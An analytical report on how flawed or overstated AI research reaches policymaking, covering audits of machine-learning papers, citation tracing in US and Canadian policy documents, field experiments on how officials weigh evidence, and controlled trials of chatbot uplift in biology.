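The best evidence is of flaws that make machine learning look more capable than it is. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the four civil-war papers and McGreivy and Hakim reran their ten comparisons, the advantage of machine learning shrank or disappeared every time. The auditors' methods partly explain this. McGreivy and Hakim only judged the baselines of articles that claimed a win, so they could not have found an unfairly strong one. The civil-war audit is more convincing because it covered all 12 papers and the errors still clustered in the ambitious ones. A likely reason is that researchers are more apt to search for a bug after a disappointing result than after a good one.

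Evidence that research exaggerates danger is weaker in that nobody has counted the cases. Summerfield and colleagues show that several influential papers claimed too much, but not what share of research on dangerous behaviour does so. Research can also make systems look safer than they are, as the BBQ example suggests. There is a very large count for understated ability, but it measures how old or weak the tested models were, not how many conclusions were wrong. The audits by Bianchi and by Coakley do not record the direction of the flaws they found.

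These findings come from different kinds of AI, which affects how they can be applied. Leakage and weak baselines turned up mostly in specialised prediction systems, where researchers train a model on their own data. A regulator looking at software that predicts crime or illness should probably expect it to perform worse in use than in the published study. There is no such rule of thumb for general-purpose language models, because errors run in both directions. A developer may overstate what a benchmark score means, and an academic paper may dismiss "AI" based on an obsolete model.

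### What an error rate leaves out

Auditors rarely sample the papers that policymakers read. Bianchi and colleagues drew theirs from technical conferences, and few officials are likely to have read an article on solving fluid equations. Gringras and Salahshoor come closer because they sampled papers on medicine, law and education, as do Summerfield and colleagues, whose subject gets a lot of press attention. But none of these auditors selected papers because a government had used them. If advisers favour the most striking papers, they may pick worse ones than average. The civil-war case is some evidence of this, although it involves only 12 papers.

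A high error rate also does not show that the errors affected any rule. Even if a quarter of the papers behind a law contain a potentially serious mistake, the mistake may be in a proof that has no bearing on the law, or several sound papers may support the same conclusion.

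## Policy documents traced back to their sources

Researchers can find out which flawed papers reach government by tracing the references in policy documents back to the original studies. This shows what an official or campaigner cited and whether the source supports the claim, but not what that person would have done without the source.

### How often policy documents cite research

Most policy documents cite no research. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17.5 million documents on all subjects in Overton, a searchable index of publications by governments, think tanks and international bodies. Only 7.7 percent contained a reference to scholarly work that Overton could identify. The share was 4.7 percent for government documents and 31.0 percent for think tank documents. Officials may also read papers they don't cite.

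Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied AI in particular in *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*. They collected nearly 10,000 policy documents and more than 1.6 million links between those documents and research articles. They found that much of the influence was indirect, mainly through intergovernmental organisations. For example, a ministry might cite an organisation's report that cites a research paper, in which case the ministry depends on the organisation's reading of that paper.

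*Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development* (Cabral and Salles-Filho, 2024) found that the research cited in AI policy documents came mostly from high-impact journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The study also used Overton, which, according to Murat and colleagues, identifies papers by searching Crossref, a registry that mainly serves academic publishers. The server that hosts most AI preprints, which are papers released before peer review, registers them elsewhere. The study may therefore have missed many citations to preprints, the form in which much AI research first appears.

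Preprints are common in the evidence that people send to American agencies. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Of the 4,451 citations to research articles in these comments, 41.9 percent were to papers that were still preprints when the comment was submitted. Commenters cited 921 different preprints, of which 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Tran and colleagues do not treat peer review as a measure of quality, which seems right given how many potentially serious mistakes Bianchi and colleagues found in papers that leading conferences had accepted.

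Tran and colleagues also found little sign that companies were overwhelming regulators with research. Comments from universities contained about eight times as many research citations as business comments of the same length. Of companies' citations to their own research, 64 percent were to preprints, but this figure is based on only 117 citations. Companies can also try to influence officials in ways that comments don't show, including lobbying and testimony.

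Tran and colleagues add that preprints' share of citations in AI policy documents rose from 5 percent in 2015 to 40 percent in 2024, a finding they credit to Suh and Byrne. A similar study, *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025), instead counted academic articles about AI and policy that cited at least one preprint. If Tran and colleagues meant this study, they misreported a finding about scholars' citations as one about governments' citations.

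Nobody seems to have counted retracted AI papers in policy documents. In medicine, researchers found that retracted trials had distorted the conclusions of 68 systematic reviews, and that 157 guideline documents used evidence from those reviews. The problem may be smaller in AI policy, since a clinical guideline usually depends on particular trials more directly than a law depends on particular papers.

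### A biosecurity bill and the study cited for it

To tell whether a source supports the claim it is cited for, someone has to read both, because counting citations does not show this. The press releases for two American bills on AI and biological weapons are short enough to check in full.

In July 2023, US senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd introduced two bills, the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act and another that called for a strategy against AI threats to public health. The Office of Senator Edward Markey (2023) said the bills would direct a senior health official to assess the risks AI poses to public health security. It referred to "increasing warnings" that AI might help people develop chemical and biological weapons, but named no study.

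In February 2025 the senators introduced a strategy bill under the same title. It would require the Secretary of Health and Human Services to develop a plan for dealing with the misuse of AI, especially to make biological or chemical weapons. This time the Office of Senator Ted Budd (2025) offered evidence in *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats*: a paper on using AI to design toxic chemicals, a study by students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and a newspaper report about the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

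Budd's office wrote that the MIT study found chatbots "can help people without laboratory training to develop viruses" that might cause pandemics. The students questioned chatbots but did not develop any virus. The study also had no control group, so it could not show whether the students would have learned as much from a web search. In a smaller mistake, Budd's office dated the chemicals paper to 2019, but the paper that fits the office's description appeared in 2022.

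The MIT study probably did not lead to the bill. Markey and Budd had already proposed the strategy in 2023, and they reused parts of their 2023 statements almost word for word in 2025. The study was circulating by July 2023, so it may have been among the warnings Markey's office mentioned. But they could have proposed a strategy for dealing with AI-assisted weapons without this study, because the same general worry could have come from many places.

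The bills called for risk assessments and a strategy, and would not have restricted anyone's use or release of an AI model. Weak evidence can justify such measures. If officials do not know whether chatbots make biological attacks easier, a study with no control group is reason enough to find out. A strategy assumes somewhat more than an assessment does, because it treats the threat as worth planning for. But if the threat had turned out to be negligible, the main loss would have been officials' time.

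### Many citations, one experiment

The same MIT study also supported an argument for withholding AI models from the public. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. Anyone can download an openly released model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. One danger the paper cited was that such models might help people make biological weapons.

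Later that year a pseudonymous critic checked all of the paper's citations on biological risk and posted the results on an online forum. The critic looked for evidence that a model gives people information they could not easily find elsewhere, and that lacking this information is what stops them from making a weapon. In the critic's view, none of the sources provided good evidence of either.

Some of the sources were only loosely relevant. Two described AI agents that could plan chemical experiments, but human experts had done much of the work in setting them up. For one agent, they had built 17 specialised tools.

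Other sources were statements by AI companies. Anthropic had reported that biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing its models. The company concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with internet access alone, although the effect was small at the time. It published this judgment without the data behind it. The policy paper also cited a newspaper article about testimony to Congress in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated the judgment, so two of the paper's citations traced back to the same opinion.

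The remaining sources were research papers. One was an overview whose author described the risks as still largely speculative and relied partly on the MIT study. Another was the MIT study itself, which several other policy papers had also cited. So apart from Anthropic's unpublished tests, the only experimental evidence that chatbots would help was one experiment without a control group.

One of the policy paper's authors accepted that the critic had a point about the quality of the biological evidence and how strongly the paper had put its case. Other readers objected that the critic had misdescribed the recommendations. The paper had not called for a ban on existing open models. In a footnote, it said it was not claiming that existing models were too risky. The footnote also said that developers should assess each model and withhold it if the risks outweighed the benefits.

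The critic admitted paying too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but still thought the paper was inconsistent. Its description of the danger seemed to be about distant future models, yet it recommended steps for governments and developers to take soon.

The critic had also attacked a newer study by some of the MIT study's researchers, in which people questioned an openly available model about a dangerous virus. One author replied that a comparison with web search would have made the study much more rigorous. The team had considered one beforehand and decided against it. The author also conceded that the study did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts, but stood by the prediction that better models would, because a capable model, unlike a textbook, can answer follow-up questions as a tutor would.

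The reply about future models is reasonable, since no experiment on a 2023 model could have shown what later models could do, and models have improved greatly since then. But a forecast needs its own evidence, such as how quickly models were improving or how much of the difficulty of making a weapon comes from lacking knowledge that a tutor could supply. The experiment provided little evidence of this kind, and arguing for the forecast directly would have made the case clearer. The forecast could still be true, and researchers later ran controlled trials to test whether chatbots help.

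The critic suspected that money explained the pattern of citations, because many of the organisations involved had received grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about risks from AI. People who worked for its grantees answered that it did not tell them what to study. Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute whose researcher argued that practical obstacles matter much more than knowledge in making biological weapons, which is evidence against the critic's suspicion. People in a small field who read and cite one another could have produced the same pattern without pressure from a funder.

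### Canada's three examples

Officials can also misdescribe a sound study. In a document explaining its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, the Canadian government gave three examples of harm from AI. Daniel Castro, who opposed the bill, checked them in *Canada's Reasons for An AI Law Do Not Stand Up to Scrutiny*. The government said that researchers had found "facial recognition systems" to be biased against women and people of colour. Castro explains that the researchers had tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, whereas facial recognition matches one face with another. He adds that in more recent US government tests, the best facial recognition programs performed about equally well across demographic groups.

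The government's other examples were a large company's hiring tool that discriminated against women, and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. According to Castro, the company was Amazon, which found the fault itself, never used the tool to evaluate applicants, and ended the project in 2017. Castro accepts that deepfakes do harm but argues the bill would not have stopped them, because the code for making them is freely available and the bill did not regulate its distribution.

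These corrections do not fully justify Castro's conclusion that Canada should stop hurrying to regulate AI. The facial recognition tests provide evidence of equal performance only for the best programs, and a police force might buy a worse one. Amazon found the problem with its tool by testing it, and a law could require less careful companies to test theirs. The government chose its examples badly, but better ones might have supported at least part of the bill.

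### A thousand state bills

People have also used weak evidence to argue for less regulation. In *1,000 AI Bills* (May 2025), Frazier and Thierer warned that American legislators had introduced a thousand bills about AI in just over four months. They wanted Congress to override state rules with a federal law. The budget bill then before Congress originally included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

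The figure of a thousand bills came from politics rather than machine learning research, but its meaning changed much as the meaning of research findings does. The R Street Institute, in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, referred to more than 1,000 "AI-related bills" in the United States, most but not all of them in the states. By July, the law firm Goodwin (2025), in *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In*, was referring to more than 1,000 "AI regulatory bills" in state capitals. The second phrase is narrower, because an AI-related bill may only set up a committee to study AI, without regulating anyone.

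Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, went through the bills behind the statistic. In *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000 AI state bills*, Adler concluded that the count did not hold up, and neither did the suggestion that the bills would hobble innovation. Winters and Weiland (2025), in *Debunking The Deregulators*, made a similar case for the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, and gave these figures for 2025:

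| What the count includes | Bills | Signed or passed |
|---|---|---|
| All state AI bills in a Vanderbilt University database, as of August | 1,065 | 219 |
| Only bills that apply to private organisations and are not limited to one sector, as of July | 56 | 6 |

Winters and Weiland also point out that state legislators introduce nearly 250,000 bills a year on all subjects, so a thousand bills would be 0.4 percent of the total. States that Donald Trump won in 2024 passed 136 of the 219 AI bills that became law, which undermines the claim that California and New York would dictate the rules.

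Their own figures also need some care. They write as if the other 846 bills had failed by August, but at least one legislature, California's, was still in session then. The narrower count of 56 leaves out bills limited to a single sector, such as a bill on AI in health insurance, which insurers would have to obey if it became law. The number of bills that matter depends on the company, but for most companies it is probably far below a thousand.

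Congress dropped the moratorium from the final act, as Goodwin reported, so the number did not decide the outcome. It may have helped get the moratorium into the bill, but the number of people who repeated it does not show that. Similar counts remain in use. *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (Free State Foundation, March 2026) called the more than 800 bills introduced that year "a remarkable volume of regulatory interest".

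### After a paper is discredited

In November 2024 an MIT doctoral student in economics released a preprint reporting that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover 44 percent more new materials. Prominent economists praised the work. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The paper is unrelated to the MIT study of chatbots that Budd's office cited.

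For about six months, any official who wanted evidence that AI speeds up science could have cited an apparently excellent study. It is unclear whether any government based a decision on it. Even if an official report from those months cited the paper, it might have been one of several studies cited on AI and productivity, and the report might have reached the same conclusion without it.

Reinhart and Rogoff's debt paper is best known for finding that average growth turned slightly negative once a country's public debt passed 90 percent of its national income. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin examined the original spreadsheet and found that a formula had left out five countries. They also objected to the paper's omission of some available data and to the way it weighted countries. After they corrected all three problems, average growth at those debt levels was 2.2 percent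 instead of minus 0.1 percent. The spreadsheet error accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference.

By December 2023, Overton listed 320 policy documents that cited the paper, from 94 sources in 23 countries, according to *The risks of using research based evidence in policymaking* (Social Science Space, 2023). The article also says the paper shaped austerity policy in the United States and Britain. The citation count cannot establish this influence, because it would include documents that criticised the paper as well as those that relied on it.

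Those who blame the paper for austerity can point to politicians who quoted it when they argued for spending cuts. Others reply that these politicians already wanted cuts, or feared that investors would stop lending to their governments after the financial crisis, and merely found the paper useful. There is some support for the second view. If the paper had been the main reason for austerity, some governments should have changed course when its errors came to light in 2013, but Britain's government continued to cut. This is not conclusive, because governments often keep a policy after losing the original reason for it, especially once they have staked their reputation on it.

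How much harm to attribute to the paper depends on the answer. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite research that links austerity in Britain to hundreds of thousands of excess deaths, and they present the case as a warning about relying on irreproducible findings. But they do not estimate how much smaller the cuts would have been without the paper, which they would need to do to attribute any of those deaths to it.

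### Citation and cause

Officials have reasons to cite evidence that did not change their minds. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 rules that US federal agencies issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text, and agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject. Love attributes this to the agencies wanting a record that would stand up in court.

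Politicians also seem to choose research that suits them. Tran and colleagues report an earlier finding that only 5 percent of the papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks aligned with the two main American parties were cited by both sides. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, also found that such papers are rare. More overlap would be likely if politicians usually read the research before choosing a policy, although the parties may cite different papers partly because they care about different subjects.

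Newson and colleagues (2018) traced 86 policy documents on childhood obesity in the Australian state of New South Wales back to the research, and concluded that the citations could not prove that the research had influenced policy. Successive drafts would be better evidence. If officials changed a provision soon after they received a study, and the new wording matched one of its findings, the study probably had some effect. The order was reversed with the Markey and Budd bills, as the senators proposed the strategy first and named the study later.

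A citation used only to justify a decision can still affect the outcome. A minister who has already decided to cut spending may need the votes of undecided colleagues, and a respected paper might persuade them. To test this for the debt paper, a historian would have to find the undecided legislators and learn what influenced their votes, and the 320 documents in Overton are unlikely to record that.

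## Field experiments on how officials use research

Experiments can give a better estimate than citations of what officials would have decided without a study, because researchers randomly choose which officials see it. The most detailed of these experiments concern schools, taxes and aid rather than AI, so they show how officials handle research in general.

### What Brazilian officials paid for a result

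*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, 764 officials, almost half of them mayors, answered questions on tablets during conference breaks. They began by estimating how much a program for young children would improve cognitive skills in their own town. The researchers then offered them the result of one of four real trials, picked at random, and told them only where it took place and how many people took part.

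Officials bid for the result with tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they offered 45 of their 100 tickets, which Hjort and colleagues value very roughly at $36. They offered about 9 percent more for the two trials with over 1,000 participants than for the two with 130 or fewer. In a follow-up survey, 59 percent of those who preferred the large trials gave statistical precision as a reason. So these officials wanted research and had some sense of what makes it reliable.

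After seeing a result, the average official moved about a third of the way from the original estimate towards the trial's finding. Officials gave more weight to larger trials, but the increase was smaller than the difference in size seemed to justify. Hjort and colleagues compared them with a Bayesian, who weighs new evidence by how precise it is relative to what they already believed. If a Bayesian gave a quarter of the weight to the Jamaican trial, with 130 participants, and the rest to their earlier belief, they would give about 78 percent to the Colombian trial, which was almost eleven times as large. The officials' pattern implies only about 38 percent. The calculation assumes that precision depends on sample size alone, and it cannot show whether officials trusted the small trials too much or the large ones too little.

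Officials' expectations depended a good deal on which trial they saw first, because the small trials had found larger effects. Officials who first saw the Jamaican trial expected a gain of 0.51 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely scores are spread), while those who first saw the large American trial expected 0.35. The difference of 0.16 is nearly as big as the gain from an extra year of high school in Brazil, about 0.2. An adviser could therefore shift a mayor's expectations considerably just by choosing the more striking of two honestly conducted studies.

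### Good news and margins of error

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked more closely at uncertainty. They recruited 400 people through workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21 percent were policymakers, such as program officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers.

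Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a hypothetical program on school enrolment, saw two invented study results, and then revised their probabilities. Vivalt and Coville randomly chose whether the results were better or worse than the participant expected. They also showed some participants narrow confidence intervals, some wide ones, and some none. A confidence interval is the range around an estimate that expresses its statistical uncertainty.

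Participants gave the new results about 17 percentage points more weight when the results were better than they had expected. This estimate excludes the most extreme responses. When Vivalt and Coville excluded more of these, the difference fell to about 8 points and could have been due to chance.

The evidence that participants neglected uncertainty is weaker, since only one of three tests comparing narrow with wide intervals was statistically significant. Vivalt and Coville also fitted a model of both biases to the answers and used it to simulate a typical participant who reads six studies. The simulated participant would expect the program to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, while a Bayesian would expect 4.1. The participant would also be too confident, with a likely range 2.2 points wide, compared with 3.2 for the Bayesian.

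Participants did take some account of uncertainty. In another part of the experiment, 308 of them divided funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. When the results for cash transfers had wide intervals, participants gave that program 8.4 percentage points less and research 5.7 points more. This is sensible if more research could change the decision. Vivalt and Coville calculate that participants would have cut cash transfers by 14.5 points if they had read the intervals correctly, but warn against relying on the exact figure.

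Hjort and colleagues found no such bias towards good news among Brazilian officials, but this may not conflict with Vivalt and Coville's result. In Brazil the large trials had the disappointing results, so officials who gave more weight to large trials would also have given more weight to bad news, which could have hidden a preference for good news. When Hjort and colleagues analysed large and small trials separately, they again found no clear bias, but those estimates are too imprecise to rule out a bias as large as the one Vivalt and Coville found.

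It is also unclear what would count as good news about AI. In these experiments, good news meant that a program worked better than expected. If officials respond the same way to a favorable study of a medical AI tool, they will trust the study too readily and may regulate the tool too lightly. The same bias would lead officials to discount a study reporting that chatbots help people make weapons, because that is bad news. But an official who already wants a new law might welcome that study. Neither experiment can show which reaction is more common.

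### How far an exaggerated study could move an official

In the Brazilian experiment, officials gave the first trial they saw a weight of about 0.37 and the second about 0.26. As a rough illustration, suppose a legislator who believes that a chatbot gives novices no uplift reads a flawed study reporting an uplift of 30 percentage points. With the first weight, the legislator would then expect an uplift of about 11 points. If a sound study later found no uplift, the second weight would lower the estimate only to about 8.

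A Bayesian who had learned something from the first study would also give less weight to the second, but one who knew the first study was worthless would have ignored it from the start. Hjort and colleagues did not tell officials that an earlier study was wrong, so their experiment may understate the effect of an open correction or retraction.

Vivalt and Coville suggest that researchers could reduce the problem by presenting uncertainty differently. They asked 877 online workers, not officials, to bid for study results of varying precision. A Bayesian would have bid about eight times as much for the most precise result as for the least precise. The workers bid 1.3 times as much when they saw confidence intervals and 1.8 times as much when they saw the equivalent sample sizes. They also bid more for a 99 percent interval than for a 95 percent interval based on the same data, which suggests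 that many did not understand the intervals.

A policy brief could easily state the sample size, which would help readers who are about to rely on a small pilot study, but it would not fix many of the faults that auditors have found in machine learning papers. Data leakage can produce a narrow confidence interval around a wrong answer, and a study with 10,000 participants still cannot measure uplift without a control group. Even an official who read every interval correctly would be wrong about such a study, so someone who knows the methods has to check the design before the result reaches the official.

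### Whether research changed a policy

The second Brazilian experiment tracked what officials later did. Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors at a national convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters reminding people to pay their taxes. A local presenter described such letters and the trials that had tested them. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later.

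About 32 percent of municipalities in the control group were using some kind of reminder. Attending the session raised the chance of using one by about 10 percentage points, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. Only 38 percent of the invited mayors had come, so the researchers estimated the effect of attending by scaling up the difference between the invited and control groups. Tax officials gave much the same answers as mayors, which makes it less likely that mayors were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

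This is good evidence that presenting research to politicians can change policy, but does not show that the quality of the research mattered. Hjort and colleagues accept that a plain recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well. If so, a confident presentation of a flawed study might have worked too. They also chose an easy case. Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and the mayors heard about them from an organisation they trusted, whereas an AI law may impose large costs on companies that will lobby against it.

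Legislators also differ from mayors in needing a majority. For *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Zelizer gave research on pending proposals to randomly chosen members of an American state legislature. In *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, published by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, he describes meeting about 75 legislators and briefing each on four bills picked at random from 16. This design lets researchers compare support for the same bill among legislators who were briefed on it and those who were not. The Niskanen Center presented the work as part of "an optimistic account of lawmakers". But Zelizer was working for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, and some of those he briefed may have trusted that source more than they would trust a stranger with a paper.

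A similar experiment on AI could show directly whether flawed research misleads legislators. Researchers could brief one group on a study's headline finding, brief another on both the finding and the study's flaws, and compare their votes. They would have to tell the first group about the flaws before any vote that mattered, so the experiment would be hard to run on a real bill.

### Stories and expert information about AI

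*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment that concerned AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff and a non-partisan AI think tank emailed about 7,300 US state legislators. Some emails offered expert information with a fact sheet. Others told a story, such as one about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, or about the arrest of Robert Williams after facial recognition software wrongly identified him. The control group received only basic information about the think tank. The researchers recorded whether legislators clicked on the fact sheet or story, signed up for a webinar, or attended it.

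*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, the paper on the experiment, found that expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control group and stories raised it by 34 percent. These are relative increases, so the number of additional legislators who engaged may be small. If 5 percent of the control group had engaged, for example, the rates would be 6.4 percent for expert information and 6.7 percent for stories. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economic competition, regardless of the legislator's party.

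If stories attract as much attention as studies, researchers cannot expect to correct policy just by writing better papers. A legislator who became interested in facial recognition because of Williams's arrest may never look at an error rate. The story is true, but it shows only that such a mistake can happen, not how often. Still, expert information attracted nearly as much attention as stories. Some legislators do follow a link to a fact sheet, and what they learn there depends on the quality of the research behind it.

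The experiment measured what legislators paid attention to, not what they believed. A legislator might click on a story out of curiosity but vote on the basis of a staff report. Schiff and Schiff also did not compare sound expert information with unsound information, so they could not test whether legislators notice the difference. They ran the experiment a year before ChatGPT appeared, when an email about AI probably had less competition for legislators' attention.

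They also found that legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more with the emails. Legislators with the least help checking a claim may therefore also be the hardest to reach with a correction.

### Surveys of officials' beliefs about AI

Surveys can measure what officials believe about AI, but not whether research led them to believe it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of local policymakers in 2022 and 2023. Even with two rounds, it is hard to separate the influence of research from that of ChatGPT, which was released to the public in November 2022.

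Party loyalty may also affect how officials respond to AI research. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that Brazilian officials favored evidence that confirmed their existing views, but that evidence concerned early-childhood programs, which may not have divided them along party lines. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff describe early AI policymaking in the United States as apparently bipartisan and examine what can make such an issue partisan. If AI becomes a partisan issue, legislators may become more selective about which studies they believe.

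A more recent survey suggests that national security officials and biologists see the risks of AI differently. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 American practitioners on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the work. Most respondents put the risk of catastrophe from losing control of AI at or above the level they considered acceptable.

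Melissa Hopkins, a biosecurity adviser quoted in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), reports that 70 percent of respondents said AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons development. Hopkins was surprised, having found less agreement among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience.

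Weak studies may have alarmed the security officials, but there are other explanations. Some may have seen classified evidence, and their work trains them to plan for capable enemies. The biologists could also be underestimating the risk. The timing may have mattered, because the survey opened in April 2026, soon after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model over its hacking ability.

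## Controlled trials that retested a claim about biological risk

Security officials and biologists disagree partly about whether a chatbot brings an untrained person any closer to making a biological weapon. Researchers cannot ethically test the whole claim, so they have used substitutes such as written plans, difficult exam questions and laboratory work with a harmless virus. The effect they find depends heavily on which substitute they choose. Their methods have improved since 2023, when the best-known studies did not compare chatbots with anything an attacker already had.

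### Two studies from 2023

The MIT study that Senator Budd's office cited is *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, which Emily Soice and colleagues released in June 2023. Students without scientific training had one hour to question several chatbots. The chatbots named four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and described in general terms how someone might obtain them. Soice and colleagues concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

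A few months later Anjali Gopal and colleagues had people ask two versions of Llama 2, a model Meta had released openly, for help with a dangerous virus. The ordinary version usually refused. The other, which had lost its safeguards through cheap retraining, gave some participants nearly all the information the researchers thought an attacker would need. This study included a comparison, but only between a model with safeguards and the same model without them. It is good evidence that people can strip safeguards from an open model, but it doesn't show what the participants would have found without a chatbot.

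Marginal risk depends on how much of this information a search engine would have given the MIT students, and their conversations don't show that. Anthropic later argued that researchers should measure AI's usefulness against "the most easily accessible alternative", meaning the internet.

### The first trials with control groups

Two trials published in January 2024 added the missing comparison. At RAND, an American research organisation, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest asked twelve teams of three to plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two chatbots. Expert graders found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Teams with one of the chatbots scored slightly below the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly above. The graders thought the plans were generally unworkable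 in all groups. The teams used ordinary versions of the chatbots, which sometimes refused to answer, so the trial may have understated how much a model without safeguards could help.

OpenAI avoided that problem, at least for its expert participants, by using a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse. It recruited 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the written answers out of ten. With GPT-4, experts scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 higher on completeness, while students scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. OpenAI described this as at most a mild uplift, and the differences were not statistically significant.

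With about 25 people in each subgroup, a real improvement of that size could easily have gone undetected. All four differences were in the same direction, which is weak evidence of a real effect, but the accuracy and completeness scores came from the same people, so they aren't separate evidence. The experts also seemed to gain more than the students. If that pattern is real, the 2023 studies may have focused on the wrong users.

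Neither trial supported the strong conclusion that Soice and colleagues drew about the chatbots of the time. But both trials still tested written plans, and a person who can write a plan may be unable to carry it out.

### The NTIA's decision on open models

At about this point, the American government had to take a position on AI models whose weights are publicly available. An executive order of October 2023 had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, for advice on them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

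In its July 2024 report, the NTIA assessed the marginal risk of open weights, meaning the risk they add to that already posed by closed models and older technology such as search engines. It judged the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government leave open weights unrestricted while collecting and evaluating evidence and preparing to act if the risks grew.

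That was a reasonable reading of the available evidence. The alarming studies had not compared the models with internet access alone, and the controlled studies had found little added risk. The NTIA also did not make the common mistake of treating a lack of evidence of marginal risk as evidence that the risk was absent. The weakness of relying on monitoring is that nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so finding a danger later can only help prevent future releases.

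### A trial in a laboratory

By early 2025, chatbots did so well on written biology tests that the results no longer eased concern about biological risk. OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. It was unclear whether novices could use such answers to get results in a laboratory, and studies of bench work were rare and small. One pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), recruited Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked at a bench and compared those who used an AI model with those who had only internet access.

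*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers paid 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone took a four-hour course on using chatbots. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

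The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was harmless. They received goals but no instructions, had to work out which of the available materials they needed, and could try each task as often as they liked.

Hong and colleagues took several precautions that the 2023 studies lacked. They publicly registered their main measure before the trial began, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. They lowered the threshold for success on one task after the trial, but before they learned who was in which group. They consulted one of their funders, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, on the design but did not give it control.

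The main measure was completion of the three core tasks, and the two groups did about equally well:

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The difference in growing cells was statistically significant only among participants who attended regularly. Comparing only these participants is less reliable, because the chatbots might have affected who kept coming. Participants with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

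Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues devised another analysis that pooled results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model's assumptions, there is roughly an 85 percent chance that AI helps at all. The upper limit of 2.62 happens to match the one for the main measure, which concerns completing the whole core sequence rather than a single typical task.

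The AI group also got further through the work. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step in 21 cases. Counting only finishers would miss people who might have succeeded with a few more weeks. Depending on the task, the researchers estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability that AI helped people advance. They had not planned the pooled estimate in advance, so it deserves less confidence than the main result.

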